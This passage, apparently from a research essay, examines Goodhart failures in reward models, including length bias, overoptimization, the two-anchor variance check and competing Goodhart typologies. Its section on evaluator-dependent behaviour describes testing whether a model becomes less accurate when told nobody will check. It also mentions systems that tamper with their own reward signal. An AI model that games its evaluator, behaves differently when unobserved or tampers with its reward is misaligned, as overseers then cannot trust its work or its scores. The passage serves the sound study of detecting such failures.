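The simplest test is to collect more data of the same kind. A bias that persists is not sampling noise, but one that shrinks could be regressional or a mild case of model insufficiency. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that beyond this point more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Four times as much data helped substantially, while four passes over the same data made no difference. The gold model labelled every pair without noise, so the extra data can't have helped by averaging out labelling errors, but it may have helped by including more kinds of answer.

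A width that shrinks with more data will end up too small if the bias persists, but the usual widths are the right kind for regressional bias. In the example with eight short and eight long answers, subtracting about 1.4 standard deviations of noise from each score makes long and short answers about equally likely to win.

More data can also miss the error because the relevant outputs are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

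| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks good over ordinary outputs, where reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, but output 3 has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. Only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs include output 3, while an optimizer picks it every time. Labelling a few of the optimizer's choices would therefore expose the problem.

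Labels on selected outputs also let a developer compare the proxy error with the width on the outputs where the comparison matters most. If the errors often exceed the widths there, the coverage condition fails, whichever Goodhart variant is responsible.

Gao and colleagues calculate how much repeated relabelling should help in reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals, the final gold score rises by βd log k, where d is the total distance from the original model and β controls how much the gold score later falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 6 ends with a gold score of 0.6, while four runs of 1.5 each end at 4.8. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail for very short runs.

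A large recovery would rule out a purely regressional failure, since relabelling leaves that loss unchanged in their formula. It would not distinguish an extremal failure from a causal one, because once the language model has begun to pad its answers, the fresh labels cover padded answers, and a reward model that can recognize padding will learn not to reward it.

Developers who have some measure of the true reward can also watch for Goodhart failure during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. But the correlation can also fall because the answers become more alike in quality. Suppose the proxy's noise has variance 1 throughout, and training makes all the answers good, which reduces the variance of true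 quality from 4 to 0.25. The correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.45, although the proxy is as accurate as before. Developers therefore also need to check whether true quality is falling, and even both checks together don't identify which variant of Goodhart failure is occurring.

### Changing the length and nothing else

Wang and colleagues define length bias as a preference for longer responses that comes from spurious correlations in the training data. This definition assumes a particular cause, which only an experiment can confirm. The experiment has to test whether added length changes the score and whether it changes the quality.

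Much of the older evidence leaves even the question about the score open. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 outputs. But if the longer outputs were also more informative, a reward model that ignored length would show the same pattern.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure the effect by having a language model rewrite each response to change one attribute, but rewriting changes other things too. In one test they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked for rewrites that began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The rewriter had also corrected the typos, so comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. When they had it rewrite the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

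Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have corrected typos. This gives the right average effect if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute. On several leading reward models of the time, the measured effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such plain comparisons.

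Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The oldest model was no better than chance at picking the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

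Only the padded answers in this experiment had been rewritten, so the comparison may include a side effect of rewriting like the kind Reber and colleagues found. A small penalty for padding could also be right, since most readers don't want 477 words where 171 will do, but it should not be large enough for a wrong answer to score higher than a padded correct one.

A developer can tell causal from extremal failures by padding answers of several starting lengths and having people judge their quality. If padding raises the score but not the quality, whatever the starting length, the failure is causal, and a width based on ordinary data won't correct it. If score and quality rise together up to 400 words and then only the score keeps rising, the failure is extremal, and the width should start to grow at about that length.

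A developer who has located the bias may not need a lower bound. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward model's activations that separated padded answers from short ones, and removed it from the activations for every answer. This reduced the length bias without making the model noticeably less accurate. The method worked poorly for the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which does not seem to lie along a single direction.

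### The two-anchor check

A second evaluator can expose the error only if it doesn't make the same one. *reWordBench* (2025) notes that language models used as judges also favour longer answers, so one of its tests of a new reward model used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (short pieces of text). The new model's choices won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be chance.

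Afrin and Shihab propose a check that uses two outside evaluators, which they call *anchors*. Let z be the error in an ensemble's mean score, so that U = V + z. The check is meant to estimate Var(z), including the shared error that can't be detected from the ensemble's scores alone. An anchor gives V + η, where η is its error. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's leaves z − η, which has variance Var(z) + Var(η) if the two errors are independent. The anchor's noise affects every judge's estimated error equally, so it is indistinguishable from shared error.

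With two anchors, one can calculate the covariance of the two differences:

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z) − Cov(z, η₁) − Cov(z, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error, the last three terms are zero, leaving only Var(z). In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise variance increased from 0 to 1, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

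The check fails if the anchors have the ensemble's bias. The mean error of the five similar judges from earlier had a variance of 4.1, of which 4 was shared. If both anchors favour length in the same way as the judges, each of the three covariances is 4, and the estimate is 4.1 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0.1, which leaves out the shared error. If the anchors instead share a bias with variance 4 that the ensemble lacks, the estimate is 8.1, which is too high.

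Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a learned judge. But if an exact checker is available, subtracting its score gives z directly, so the second anchor is unnecessary. The check would be most useful for open-ended questions, which have no exact checker.

Their audits suggest that independence is hard to achieve there. They compared two reward models from different families on answers written by a small language model. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were quality plus an independent error, the correlation should not be negative, so the assumption probably fails on open-ended prompts. The positive correlation on GSM8K doesn't confirm independence either, since it would also appear if both models scored longer answers higher.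 The estimated loss from the ensemble's choices on open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. They also tried programming problems with an exact test, but the language model solved none of them. So far, only the simulation has confirmed that the two-anchor formula recovers the right value.

Even a valid variance estimate has limited use in pessimistic optimization. It gives a single variance for a whole class of answers, so pessimism subtracts the same penalty from every answer's score and the choice doesn't change. The estimate can still indicate how far to trust the chosen answer's score, and perhaps when to stop searching.

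### Whether behaviour follows the evaluator

To test for strategy, the developer keeps the trained model fixed and changes what she tells it about the evaluator. For example, she might say that a judge who penalizes length will grade the next answers. If long answers are only a habit from training, they should continue. But shorter answers would not prove strategy, because an honest writer also adapts to the reader.

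A better test changes something that an honest writer would ignore, such as whether anybody will check the facts. If accuracy drops when the context indicates that nobody will check, the model's good behaviour depended on the evaluator, and widths estimated from checked answers would not apply to unchecked ones. Finding no drop is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test.

### Objections to the four variants

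This test also shows that adversarial Goodhart differs in kind from regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart, because it describes who makes the proxy and goal diverge rather than how they diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an adversary works by creating or worsening the other three effects. An agent that pads its answers to please a known evaluator is therefore an example of both causal and adversarial Goodhart, and nobody can show that the four categories are mutually exclusive or complete. The adversarial category is very broad, covering both executives who inflate reported earnings and a system that tampers with its own reward signal. It may be clearer to ask separately which statistical failure occurred and whether anybody was seeking it.

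Regressional Goodhart may also not belong on the list. Goodhart's remark was about regularities that collapse under pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as such a collapse. With normal noise, however, the shrinkage formula holds at every score. Height is as good a guide to basketball ability among very tall players as among shorter ones, though an imperfect guide for both. On this view, the loss from noise is just a result of imperfect measurement. One could keep the category by counting only the loss that people fail to expect, which is often large because people see a high correlation and expect the top scorer to be the best option.

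A mapping from 2019 arranges the four failures by the stage at which a designer's intention gets lost. Regressional failure occurs when even the best proxy available in the chosen form differs from what the designer wants. Extremal failure occurs when the proxy she writes down matches that best proxy only in ordinary situations. Causal failure occurs when the system tampers with how the proxy is computed. Adversarial failure has no stage of its own, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any of them. The boundary between regressional and extremal failure is uncertain, since a badly chosen form can also fail in extreme cases. The mapping helps designers find remedies. They can treat a badly written proxy less literally, which is what pessimism does, but to stop tampering they have to remove the system's influence over the score or its incentive to use that influence.

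Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about how an action affects the goal. The mistake may concern which variables cause which, the shape of the relation, or the distribution of the noise. These correspond roughly to causal, extremal and regressional Goodhart. Mateusz separately classifies why the belief was wrong. The chooser may have learned it wrongly, the world may have changed afterwards, or the chooser's own action may have changed things. An adversary can be one reason the world changed. This typology avoids mixing mechanisms with agents, but it doesn't show whether a given lower bound is safe.

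### Dividing failures by coverage

A pessimist can divide cases more directly by whether the range of values she allows for each option contains the true value. If it does for every option, her guarantee holds, whichever variant caused the errors. Examples from earlier sections show that, under each variant, the ranges may or may not contain the true values.

| Variant | The range contains the truth | The range misses the truth |
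|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Normal noise, with widths that allow for the number of options | Heavy-tailed noise, with the same widths |
| Extremal | Quadratic curve fitted to the fertilizer trials | Straight line fitted to the same trials |
| Causal | Confounding limit Γ of 2 or more | Γ of 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 5 cm margin when each false centimetre costs 0.2 | Same margin when it costs 0.1 |

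Coverage is therefore a better predictor than the Goodhart variant of whether the guarantee holds. It is a poorer predictor of whether pessimism improves on greedy choice. When all scores are equally noisy, the pessimistic and greedy rules choose the same option, even if the range contains every true value. The Gaussian process's range missed the true value at a dose of 40, but this did not harm the grower.

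The four variants are more useful before a developer knows whether her ranges are wide enough, because she can use them to predict how the error will respond to more data, stronger optimization or a new evaluator. She can't predict this from coverage alone. For example, if she knows only that her ranges are too narrow for long answers, she has no reason to choose a padding experiment over collecting more data of the same kind. She will choose the experiment if she suspects that the error is causal.
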